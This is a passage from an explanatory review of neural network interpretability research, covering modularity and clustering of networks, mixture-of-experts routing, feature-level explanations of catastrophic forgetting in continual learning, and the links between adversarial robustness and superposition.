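| Small convolutional network, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional network, ten kinds of picture, with dropout and pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

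Six large image classifiers were also more modular than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions, but sometimes only slightly. ResNet-50's n-cut was 4.125, compared with 4.185 after shuffling. Even in the pruned digit network with dropout, about 70% of a group's connection strength leaves the group (8.35/12), compared with 77% after shuffling. These networks are more modular than chance would predict, but their groups are far from separate enough to study individually.

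The structure seems to come from learning. Networks that failed to learn random labels for random images were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies, but all ten networks that memorised a smaller set without dropout were more clusterable than theirs. Tasks with separable parts may also encourage modularity. Pruned networks trained to add two digits shown side by side (modulo 10) had an n-cut 0.72 below the shuffled average, compared with 0.11 below when both digits were always the same and the network only had to name the digit. With pictures of clothing instead of digits, however, the two tasks gave nearly the same result.

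### Do the groups do distinct jobs?

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether groups found this way also specialise. They compared each group's neurons in a layer with 19 random sets of the same size from that layer. In one test they removed each set of neurons and measured how much accuracy fell, and in another they synthesised an image to excite the whole set at once.

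The networks had more groups of high importance than chance would produce, but the typical group was often no more important than a random set of neurons. Removing a group usually harmed performance more evenly across classes than removing random neurons did, so the groups did not specialise by class. The groups may detect features that many classes share, such as textures, but the tests can't identify what a group does. Hod and colleagues propose the tests as a way to find groups worth examining more closely.

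The synthesised images also suggest some specialisation, since a single image could excite a group more strongly than a random set of neurons. This is unsurprising for groups formed from neurons with correlated activations. It is more informative for groups formed from weights alone, but the effect in those groups was small, roughly 9 to 15% in VGG-16, one of the large image classifiers.

### Ways to train a modular network

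The simplest way to make a network modular is to build it with separate branches that don't connect until they join near the output. Räuker and colleagues call this hard modularity. It guarantees modular structure, but the branches may learn the same job, as in the classifier with two halves. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (2018) goes further, with a model that answers questions about pictures using explicit modules and a layout that determines how they combine. The model was less accurate than a leading non-modular one. According to the paper, a model can also learn to produce a sensible-looking layout by imitating examples while solving the problem another way.

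Engineers can also change the starting weights instead of the architecture. Filan and colleagues assigned each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, then multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. This keeps the average size of the weights the same. After ordinary training and pruning, the digit network had an n-cut of 5.75 instead of 8.88 and about the same accuracy. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

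Another approach is to penalise connections between groups throughout training. If the groups are fixed in advance, the share of a layer's squared weights that lies inside them is

C = (Σ w² inside groups) / (Σ w² overall)

and training minimises the ordinary loss minus λC. With four equal groups, random weights give a C of about 0.25, and completely separate groups give 1.

A penalty on connection length lets groups of neurons form without anyone choosing them. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave every neuron a position in space and penalised long connections more than short ones. For example, if the penalty is a connection's weight times its length, a weight of 2 adds a penalty of 2 between neurons one unit apart and 10 between neurons five units apart. Training therefore favours clusters of neighbours. Two neurons that work together may start far apart, so the method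 also periodically swaps neurons' positions. On simple tasks, such as computing a formula, the resulting networks had visible modules that matched parts of the task. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the approach to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards.

Gradient routing, introduced in 2024, directly assigns functions to parts of a network by letting engineers choose which weights each kind of data can change during training. In the small classifier, they could set the gradients for dog photographs to zero everywhere except in ten chosen neurons. Only those neurons would learn from the dog photographs, so removing them should eliminate most of the classifier's ability to recognise dogs. The separation may be incomplete, because the other neurons can still learn about fur from cat photographs.

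### Smaller circuits without specialised groups

The clearest tests of whether modular training helps interpretation penalized connections between groups of neurons. In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) trained a small convolutional network, with four groups in one layer, to sort pictures into ten classes. It had a clusterability score of 0.99 and performed about as well as a network trained without the penalty.

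They then used ACDC, the automated method described earlier, to extract a circuit for each class. The ordinary network's circuits had 61% more parameters on average, with a range of 33% to 90% across classes. For handwritten digits, the range was 8% to 68%.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, argue that the circuits shrank because the network reorganised itself, not just because the penalty removed connections. They point out that only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters connect different groups. But each circuit contains at most about 1% of the network, or some 2,700 parameters, so losing even part of those 1,024 connections could explain much of the shrinkage.

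The 2024 experiment also seemed to show that the groups specialised. With only one group switched on, the network could still recognise certain classes, and the classes it recognised best depended on the group. The 2025 paper compared these networks with ordinary ones and found that groups in the ordinary networks also specialised by class. The penalty had therefore separated the groups without making their functions any more distinct.

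Results for language models were worse. When Golechha and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemma on chemistry questions, the groups did not specialise by type of question with or without the penalty, and the modular version performed worse. For about 80% of the samples, no single group in the layer they tested in a modular GPT-2 could make the right prediction alone. The researchers suggest that the penalty may work at the wrong level of detail, since the groups might specialise in subtasks they had not thought to test.

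They also argue that modularity leaves less room for superposition, because a feature confined to one group has far fewer nearly perpendicular directions available. This is plausible if later layers process each group separately, but if they mix the groups, a feature can still spread over the whole layer.

### Mixture-of-experts language models

Many large language models already have modules, because engineers build them as mixtures of experts to save computing power. In these models, a layer has many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, in place of one large block. For each token, a small component called the router chooses which experts to run. A typical router gives each expert e a score by comparing the token's hidden state h with a learned vector rₑ. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

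output = Σ gₑ Expertₑ(h), where gₑ = exp(rₑ·h) / Σ exp(rⱼ·h)

Both sums include only the chosen experts. If four experts score 3, 2, 0 and −1 and the router keeps two, the first gets a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27, and the other two do not run. Each such layer selects its own experts for each token.

The router shows when each expert runs, information that an ordinary block of neurons doesn't provide. *Conditional computation in neural networks* (2024), a review of such designs, says that plots of routing decisions nearly always give useful insights, but that the field lacks principled benchmarks for analysing them. Routing also doesn't guarantee that each expert has a distinct job. Two experts could learn the same thing and split the tokens between them, or a combination of experts could do one job together. With 64 experts and two chosen for each token, there are 2,016 possible pairs.

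*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), which examines a wide range of existing models, finds that experts mostly carry out particular linguistic and semantic tasks, rather than specialising in broad topics or simply processing particular tokens. An expert might, for example, complete people's names in many kinds of text, rather than specialise in medicine or the token "the". This could explain why someone who sorts texts by subject finds little specialisation, even though the experts do different things.

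The same work finds that neurons inside experts are closer to having a single meaning than neurons in ordinary blocks, and that the gap is wider in models that run a smaller share of their experts for each token. It cites earlier toy-model experiments in which sparser routing reduced superposition. Those experiments are important support for a causal explanation because the models compared in this work can differ in more than their routing.

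*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) tests whether a more readable router makes experts more specialised. In its model with 559 million parameters and 256 experts per layer, experts in an early layer matched stable categories of meaning or grammar. But a standard router trained with the same recipe grouped tokens about as coherently, so the recipe seems to matter more than the kind of router.

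These scores measure how similar an expert's top 20 tokens are to each other. Like a neuron's top examples, these tokens may be unrepresentative of the tokens it processes, and they show when the expert runs but not what it does. Together, the two studies are good evidence that many experts have functions people can name, but they don't establish that every expert does, or that a name describes everything an expert does.

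### How well has post hoc grouping worked?

In a 2022 survey, Räuker and colleagues concluded that methods for dividing trained networks into modules had achieved "very limited success in finding highly-composite partitionings". Stephen Casper, one of the survey's co-authors, had himself worked on the studies by Filan, Hod and their colleagues.

Later results mostly support the verdict for groups based on weights. In 2025, Golechha and colleagues divided a layer of an ordinary image classifier into two groups and found that C was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. They found similar results for a small Pythia language model. They also tested Räuker and colleagues' suggestion to combine post hoc grouping with modular training, using spectral clustering to choose the groups before applying the penalty. This gave a slightly better starting point, but the advantage disappeared during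 training, so Golechha and colleagues used arbitrary groups instead.

Grouping neurons can save computing power even if the groups don't have functions that a person can name. MoEfication, a method from 2022, divides the neuron blocks of a trained language model into experts and runs only some of them for each input.

The verdict also doesn't mean that ordinary networks lack specialised parts. The weight masks described earlier revealed largely separate weights for two sums in the same network, but that method started from a known task. Connection strength alone seems to be a poor guide to such parts, partly because two groups can be strongly connected so that one can suppress the other.

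## Continual learning and the specialisation of weights and neurons

Continual learning methods also specialise parts of a network for different tasks, but they do so to stop the network from forgetting old tasks when it learns new ones. This specialisation might make weights and neurons easier to explain, and researchers might use interpretability tools to explain why networks forget.

### Why networks forget

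Researchers identified catastrophic forgetting in the late 1980s. It happens because training changes whichever weights reduce the error on the current data, even if an earlier task depends on them.

Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its first task is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), and it learns the weights (1, 1). Its second task is to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Only w₁ affects this output, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The model now outputs 4 on the first task. It has forgotten that task even though it has the capacity for both, since the weights (3, −1) would solve them.

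According to *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026), Robert French observed in 1991 that forgetting comes from overlap between distributed representations. Many methods therefore give each task its own parameters. *Continual Learning with Neuron Activation Importance* (2021) lists this as one of three main approaches. The others are replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training data, and penalties on changing important weights.

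### Three ways to protect a task

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses a penalty. While the network learns a new task, training minimises

loss on the new task + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and λ sets how strongly the weights are protected. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive the old task's predictions are to that weight. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds a penalty of 1.25 if F = 10 but only 0.0125 if F = 0.1. The network therefore learns the new task mainly by changing weights that mattered little to the old one.

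EWC scores each weight separately, which can mislead when weights work together. In the two-weight model, both weights have F = 1 for the first task. Changing them from (1, 1) to (3, −1) gives a penalty of ½(2² + 2²) = 4, even though the first task's answer stays the same. Changing only w₁ from 1 to 3 gives a smaller penalty of 2 but makes the answer wrong.

Progressive networks, which Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2016, add a new set of neurons for each task and freeze the old ones. The new neurons can receive the old neurons' activations as input, so the network can use earlier learning without altering it. This prevents forgetting, but the network grows with every task.

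PackNet, published by Mallya and Lazebnik in 2018, fits several tasks into a network of fixed size. It trains on the first task, prunes the smallest weights, retrains the rest briefly and freezes them. The pruned weights are then free for the next task. If each task kept half of the free weights in the small classifier, the first would get 26,925 of the 53,850 weights and the second about 13,460. To run an old task, PackNet switches off the weights trained for later tasks.

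### Does a task label explain a weight?

Räuker and colleagues count continual learning methods that specialise parts of a network by task as intrinsic because researchers can describe each part by the task it serves. They also argue that adding neurons for new tasks makes a single neuron less likely to detect features of several unrelated tasks.

EWC, progressive networks and PackNet support the idea of specialised weights to different degrees. EWC measures how important a weight is to each task, but an important weight isn't necessarily specialised, since it can have F = 10 for one task and F = 9 for another. In progressive networks and PackNet, each trainable part belongs to the task that set its value. But later tasks can also use the frozen parts, so a weight labelled "first task" may also be essential to the third. Ablating the weight and testing the network on every task would show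 whether it is.

Even when part of a network is correctly labelled as serving only one task, the label does not show what that part computes. A neuron used only to tell dogs from cats might detect ears, fur or the grass that dogs tend to stand on, and it could also be polysemantic within that task.

Since the 2022 survey, much of the work on specialised neurons has aimed mainly to prevent forgetting, and interpretation has remained a side issue. *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs* (2024) finds the neurons specific to a task in a language model and updates only those. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) ranks neurons by their Shapley values for the current task and freezes the weights of the top ones. With five tasks and 100 neurons, each task might get 20. These rankings are more informative than a record of which task came first because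 they measure how much a task depends on each neuron, but they don't identify what the neuron detects.

### Forgetting as a change in features

Interpretability has contributed more to explaining forgetting. In 2021, Ramasesh and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity measure described earlier, to compare a network's layers before and after it learned a new task. They found that forgetting was concentrated in the deeper layers. This showed where representations changed, but not what happened to any particular feature.

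Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe the change feature by feature. They assume that a layer's activation vector is a sum of feature vectors φᵢ, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present in the input. Learning a new task can rotate a feature vector or change its length. Either change can reduce the feature's allocated capacity, which measures how cleanly a linear readout could recover it:

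Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself. The table works this out for a layer with two features.

| Angle between the features | Lengths | Capacity of the first | Capacity of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 1 and 1 | 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 60° | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 90° | 0.5 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rotating two features towards each other reduces the capacity of both. Shrinking one, which Masip and colleagues call fading, reduces its capacity only if the features overlap, in which case the other feature gains capacity.

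A network can also forget without losing capacity, when a feature's direction changes but later layers still read the old one. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment. If a feature vector of length 1 rotates by 60° and the readout stays fixed, the readout gets half the signal. If the feature is still perpendicular to the others, a new readout can recover it completely, but later layers can't restore lost capacity.

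### Best and worst cases

To find out when these changes occur, Masip and colleagues analysed a model that reads its answer from the feature vectors with a single readout vector w. One training step on a new task changes feature i by

Δφᵢ = −η(Σⱼ γⱼMᵢⱼ − βᵢ)w

Here η is the learning rate, and γⱼ = w·φⱼ is how strongly the readout relies on feature j. Mᵢⱼ is the average product of the strengths of features i and j in the new data, and βᵢ is the average product of feature i's strength and the correct answer.

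In the best case, the new task never activates the old task's features, so Mᵢⱼ and βᵢ are zero and the new task doesn't change the old feature vectors. These vectors can still shrink if training uses weight decay, a common setting that reduces all weights slightly at every step.

The worst case in the analysis is a feature that is active in both tasks but indicates opposite answers in them. Suppose the only feature is always present at strength 1 and γ is 0.5. The bracket equals 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 if the correct answer in the new task is 1, and 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5 if it is −1, so the feature vector moves three times as far in the second case.

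Masip and colleagues tested these predictions by training a model with 80 features in 20 dimensions on five tasks in sequence. When the tasks used separate features, the model forgot almost nothing. When they shared all their features, performance on earlier tasks fell by 21% if the features kept the same meaning, 33% if their meaning reversed and 36% if they became uninformative. Forgetting was at least as severe with uninformative features as with conflicting ones, probably because training on the new task did not reward preserving them.

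Some of this loss came only from misalignment between the features and the old readouts. When meanings stayed the same, training new readouts reduced the loss to nearly zero. The features were intact, but their vectors had grown longer, so the old readouts overshot. CKA remained high in this case and so didn't reveal the problem. When meanings reversed, the loss was still 16% with new readouts, even though capacity had increased. Masip and colleagues attribute this to a rearrangement of the features that made some combinations harder to separate, so allocated capacity alone doesn't determine what a network can recover.

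Adding layers to the encoder made forgetting worse. When tasks shared features that had become uninformative, the added depth destroyed most of the features' capacity. Some forgetting occurred even when tasks had separate features, apparently because feature vectors changed length. The extra layers were linear and added no expressive power, which isolates the effect of depth, but layers with ReLU might behave differently.

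### Following features through training

In a real network, researchers have to discover the features and then recognise them again after each task. Crosscoders do both. Where an SAE reads one layer of one model, this kind of crosscoder reads the same layer at several stages of training and describes all of them with one list of feature strengths:

f = g(Σₜ Eₜaₜ + b), âₜ = Dₜf + cₜ

The vector aₜ holds the layer's activations after task t, and g keeps only a few entries active. Each stage has its own dictionary Dₜ, but column i represents the same feature in every dictionary, so researchers can measure how that feature's vector has rotated, grown or shrunk from one task to another.

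Masip and colleagues applied crosscoders to a small Vision Transformer, a transformer that processes patches of an image as tokens. The model learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 two at a time, starting with dogs and trucks, with a separate output layer for each pair. In the second-to-last layer, they tracked the five features that mattered most to each task. Accuracy on old tasks fell, but the overlap between features hardly changed. The vectors of important features grew while the model learned their task and shrank afterwards, which suggests fading.

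To check whether misalignment was responsible, they built new output layers from the features' current vectors. This restored accuracy on the first task but barely helped on the others, so they concluded that fading was the main cause. The inference is plausible but indirect, because the rebuilt output layers could also have failed if the crosscoder had missed some of the information. Training new output layers on the old data would be a more direct test.

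Earlier layers gained capacity during training, whereas previous work had found them stable. In a second experiment, where one output layer covered all ten classes, overlap seemed to matter more. These results come from a small model trained with four random seeds, and Masip and colleagues call them preliminary. They also haven't tested how much the conclusions depend on the crosscoder, whose features may change with the random seed as SAE features do.

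The crosscoder showed that several of the most important features for telling dogs from trucks responded to backgrounds such as asphalt and grass, which accuracy scores would not reveal. Some of what the network later forgot may therefore have been a shortcut based on these backgrounds.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies the same tool to language models during pretraining, for example after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. It also compares each feature's estimated effect on a task at different stages, which matters because a feature can persist after the model stops using it. However, pretraining on one large mixture of text differs from learning separate tasks in sequence, so explaining catastrophic forgetting with this method would require a different experiment.

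### Which features are most at risk

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, asked whether overlapping features are easier to forget. They created synthetic data from known features. One fixed random network turned each combination of features into an input, and another assigned its class. A trainable network learned to compress the input and predict the class. In one version, it compressed 50 features into a layer of nine neurons. Each task used a different set of features, and training included replay.

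The researchers presented each feature alone and recorded the layer's activation vector wᵢ. They measured the feature's strength by the vector's length, Rᵢ, and its overlap by how far the other features extend along its direction:

Sᵢ = Σ_{j≠i} (wⱼ·wᵢ/Rᵢ)²

They then fitted an equation that uses a feature's current strength, its overlap and the time since it first appeared in training to predict how fast it gains or loses strength.

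Weak features that overlapped heavily lost strength fastest, especially soon after the network first learned them. Strong features held up even when they overlapped heavily. Sparser data led to more overlap but not necessarily to more forgetting. Overlap dipped at the start of each new task and then rose again.

These measures are closely related to allocated capacity. Substituting them into Masip and colleagues' formula gives

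Cᵢ = Rᵢ² / (Rᵢ² + Sᵢ)

A weak feature with high overlap therefore has low allocated capacity. With an overlap of 0.25, a feature of length 1 has a capacity of 0.8, and one of length 0.5 has a capacity of 0.5. Masip and colleagues treat low capacity as a form of damage, and Wasilewski and colleagues' results suggest that it also makes further damage more likely.

Their assumptions differ in several ways:

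| | Masip and colleagues' toy model | Wasilewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features shared between tasks | From none to all | None |
| Encoder | Linear | Several layers with ReLU |
| Replay | No | Yes |
| Main outcome | Performance and feature geometry | Feature strength |

According to Masip and colleagues' analysis, tasks with separate features should not disturb each other, yet Wasilewski and colleagues observed losses in that setting. The two results are compatible because the analysis lets each feature vector change independently, while in an ordinary network the same weights produce many feature vectors, so changing the weights for one feature can move the vectors of others. Replay also keeps activating the old features during later training.

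Wasilewski and colleagues' evidence is limited because all features were equally sparse, which is unlikely in real data. The coefficients of the fitted equation also varied between runs, although the direction of the main effects was stable. The study doesn't establish that a loss of feature strength causes a loss of accuracy. Masip and colleagues give an example of features that grew while performance fell, so feature strength and accuracy don't always fall together.

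### Using features to prevent forgetting

If separate features protect old knowledge, updating only a few relevant parts of a language model should reduce forgetting. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) supports this by using a model with a large set of memory slots and updating only those that new facts activate much more than pretraining data does. Learning new facts lowered the model's score on an existing question-answering test by 11%, compared with 89% when all the weights could change and 71% with LoRA, which trains small added matrices.

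Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, argue that EWC works poorly in language models because each weight serves many unrelated concepts, so protecting a weight for one concept restricts the others too. Their method protects SAE features instead. It records which features a new task activates and penalises changes in the rest beyond a set budget. With a budget of 0.1, for example, an average change of 0.3 adds a penalty of (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04 before weighting, and a change of 0.05 adds none. A second penalty applies if the task's own features change too little, so that the model can still learn the task.

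A replay version stores activations from 200 training sequences per task and keeps every feature close to its old value on those activations. *SAE-FD* (2026) also preserves SAE features on stored activations, but tries to match their old values exactly. The table gives the average final score across all tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Eight varied tasks, Gemma 2 9B | Eight varied tasks, Llama 3.1 8B | Ten biomedical tasks, Gemma 2 9B |
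|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.379 | 0.556 | 0.482 |
| EWC | 0.524 | 0.564 | 0.477 |
| SAE features, no stored data | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.501 |
| SAE-FD | 0.565 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| SAE features with replay | 0.559 | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| O-LoRA | 0.627 | 0.602 | 0.509 |

Without stored data, protecting features beat EWC by only 0.011 to 0.024, and for Gemma on the varied tasks the difference is within the variation between training runs. However, it stores only 197 kilobytes per task, compared with 6.5 gigabytes for EWC. O-LoRA gives each task its own added weights, much as progressive networks add neurons, and did best on the varied tasks without using interpretable features. The replay version's large lead on the biomedical tasks is the strongest result in favour of features.

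Ning and colleagues ran two further tests of whether weights and neurons can be described by task. In the first, they could separate task-relevant SAE features from the rest with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.88, but for neurons the AUC was 0.50, which is no better than chance. In the second, protecting weights for one task constrained other tasks' features 91–96% as much as that task's own, compared with 43–61% when they protected features instead. This is good evidence that importance scores don't reveal specialised weights in an ordinary language model, but it doesn't apply to networks that reserve parts for each task from the start.

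A method's success at preventing forgetting doesn't show that its features are meaningful, however. Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, train an SAE after each task and use it to choose which changes in an image model's representations to penalise. Combined with replay, their method beat the best standard method by 3 to 12 percentage points on three image datasets with a pretrained model, though it also stored more data. They don't assume that the protected directions correspond to concepts, and in the main experiments their SAEs had fewer features than the layer had dimensions.

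## Adversarial robustness and interpretable features

Adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool and seems to make them easier to interpret. Superposition could explain both effects, but studies of trained networks conflict on whether adversarial training reduces it.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network misclassify it, although a person would still classify it correctly. If a classifier f classifies a photograph x correctly, the attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than a limit ε, that makes f(x + δ) differ from f(x). The limit may apply to the largest change in any pixel or to the length of δ as a vector.

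The changes can be tiny because their effects add up. Suppose that raising any one of the small classifier's 1,024 pixels by 1 shifts the difference between the scores (the dog score minus the cat score) by 0.05, upwards for half the pixels and downwards for the rest. The effects of random changes of 0.01 per pixel mostly cancel out, and typically shift the difference by about 0.016. An attacker who chooses the direction of every change can shift it by 1,024 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.51, 32 times as much.

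The gradient of the loss gives the right direction for each pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a widely used attack, takes a small step in that direction, cuts back any change that exceeds ε, and repeats. Adversarial training runs an attack like this on the training data and trains the network on the results. Its objective is

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct answer, and E is the average over the training data. The attack maximises the loss, and training then adjusts the weights to minimise that maximum. PGD only approximates the maximum, so a network can resist the attacks used in training and still be fooled by a stronger one. Training also takes much more computation. With ten attack steps per image, each update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

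### Four links between robustness and interpretability

Räuker and colleagues list four connections between interpretability and adversarial robustness: more interpretable networks are more robust, more robust networks are more interpretable, interpretability tools help people design adversarial inputs, and adversarial inputs help people interpret networks. Some of their evidence comes from work outside inner interpretability.

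An example of interpretable networks being more robust is the work of Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez, who in 2018 added a penalty on the input gradient to the training loss:

loss + λ‖∂loss/∂x‖²

A small change δ to the input raises the loss by at most about ‖δ‖ times the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. If a penalty on this length reduces it from 3 to 1, a change of length 0.1 can raise the loss by only about 0.1 instead of 0.3. The penalty also makes maps of the gradient easier for people to read. But because it limits sensitivity directly, the improved readability may not be what makes the network more robust.

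In 2020 Joel Dapello and colleagues replaced the first stage of several image classifiers with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, where the brain begins its detailed processing of what the eyes see. The model's filters respond to patterns that are easy to describe, such as edges at a particular angle, and the resulting networks were more robust. But the model also adds random noise to imitate real neurons, and noise can make a network harder to attack whether or not its filters are easy to interpret, so the added robustness may not come from the filters.

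The best-known evidence that robust networks are more interpretable comes from Logan Engstrom and colleagues, who in 2019 studied what a layer's activation vector preserves of a photograph. They started from a different image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same vector as the photograph. The adjusted image looked like the photograph when the network was adversarially trained, but usually looked nothing like it when the network was trained in the ordinary way. Images synthesised to excite a single neuron in the adversarially trained network also showed recognisable patterns without the regularisation that ordinary networks need. The images from the two kinds of network clearly look different, but people may still misjudge what a neuron responds to, as with other synthesised images.

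Interpretability tools have also helped people design attacks. Shan Carter and colleagues (2019) mapped the patterns that an image classifier detects, and noticed that some of the patterns associated with great white sharks looked like the stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the classifier labelled the image "great white shark". The attack tested their interpretation, because it would probably have failed if they had misunderstood the pattern.

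An attack can also be the starting point for an explanation. Casper and colleagues attacked classifiers by altering the latent representation inside an image generator instead of altering pixels. The resulting patches contained recognisable objects and textures, which suggested what the classifier associated with the wrong answer. They then checked these ideas by pasting ordinary pictures into photographs. Researchers can use the same approach to look for flaws deliberately planted in a network.

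### Robust and non-robust features

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples exist because networks learn patterns that help predict the right answer but that people don't notice. A feature is robust if it still predicts the right answer after a small adversarial change to the input. A non-robust feature predicts the right answer on ordinary data, but such a change can reverse what it indicates.

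To separate them, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets. For one set, they changed each image slightly until an ordinary network gave a chosen wrong answer, then relabelled the image with that answer. For example, a picture of a cat, changed invisibly so that the network classified it as a dog, was labelled "dog". The labels looked wrong to a person, but networks trained on this set still classified many ordinary test images correctly. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in unaltered images of the assigned class.

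They made another set of images with an adversarially trained network, keeping only the features that network relied on. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way had some resistance to attack, even though its training included no adversarial examples. This suggests that robustness depends partly on which features are in the training data.

These results complicate interpretability because, if an ordinary classifier relies on patterns people can't see, an explanation that uses only familiar concepts will be incomplete, however well it matches the visible patterns. Adversarial training might make networks more interpretable by reducing their reliance on imperceptible patterns.

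### How superposition could make a network vulnerable

The superposition account locates the weakness in how a network stores its features. The pentagon described earlier, with five features in two dimensions, shows how an attack would work. Before the bias, the network's reading of feature 1 is

x₁ + 0.309(x₂ + x₅) − 0.809(x₃ + x₄)

An attacker can raise this reading without changing feature 1. Raising features 2 and 5 by 0.025 each and lowering features 3 and 4 by 0.066 each, a change of length 0.1, raises the reading by about 0.12. Changes to the other features would not affect the reading if the five directions were perpendicular. The attack looks like unrelated noise to a person who sees only the input.

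Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks as superposition increased. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated this test and found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. They then tried a stronger attack on 30 models that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. They varied how often the features were present to change how much superposition each model learned. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the models stored features as opposite pairs.

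They also tested the reverse direction by training new models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these models had fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference between two features was about twice as high in the standard model as in the robust one.

These results are good evidence of causation in the toy model, since the researchers changed one property and the other changed in response. But both measures depend on the lengths of the feature vectors and the angles between them. If adversarial training made every vector 29% shorter without changing the angles, interference would also fall by half. Gorton and Lewis report that robust and standard models arranged their features in strikingly similar ways, so shorter vectors could explain some of the reduction. The robust models were also often harder to attack than expected from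 their level of superposition, which suggests that other factors matter too.

Nobody can count the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a stand-in for the image classifier ResNet18. At any given sparsity, SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis. Another possible explanation is that a robust network ignores fine detail, so its activations vary in fewer ways and are easier to reconstruct. It would then have fewer features, but they could overlap as much as those of a less robust network.

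In the last group of layers, PGD attacks raised the average number of active SAE features from 126 to 351. The account predicts this increase if attacks work by disturbing many features at once. However, activations that differ from an SAE's training data may switch on many of its features for other reasons.

### Do attacks exploit interference?

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism on a task where the correct answer is always known. Each input is a list of numbers divided into k groups, one for each class, and the right answer is the group with the largest total. A network with encoder matrix W compresses the list into m dimensions and scores class c with a vector w_c. To push the answer from class a towards class b most efficiently, an attacker should change the input by

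δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_b − w_a)

Suppose a network has three classes in two dimensions, with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), and the encoder uses the same directions. If w₃ = (0.71, 0.71), the best attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the group of numbers for class 3. If w₃ = (0.71, −0.71), the attack lowers that group by more than it changes either of the others, even though class 3 is neither the original class nor the target. Both networks have the same number of classes and dimensions, so the difference between the attacks comes from the arrangement of the vectors.

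PGD's attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula, compared with about zero for random directions. The network is linear, so the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores. PGD follows gradients, so this agreement is expected. It confirms the algebra but doesn't show how much superposition contributes to vulnerability.

Varying the amount of compression is more informative. When the network had a dimension for every class, none of 1,000 attempts produced a successful attack that left the true answer unchanged. The table gives accuracy under attack for different amounts of compression.

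| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy falls along each row, and comparing the rows largely rules out the possibility that extra classes just made the task harder. Accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, but only 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions. This is strong evidence that compression can make a network vulnerable even when the data contain no misleading patterns of the kind Ilyas and colleagues described.

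The account may also explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Rotating all of a network's internal vectors together leaves the best attack unchanged, so networks whose vectors are arranged the same way relative to each other have the same weaknesses. When the input numbers were independent, networks trained from different random seeds arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

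Stevinson and colleagues then studied vision transformers with a narrow layer inserted before the class scores. They used the class vectors to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Without a narrow layer, strong weight decay also made the network use fewer dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

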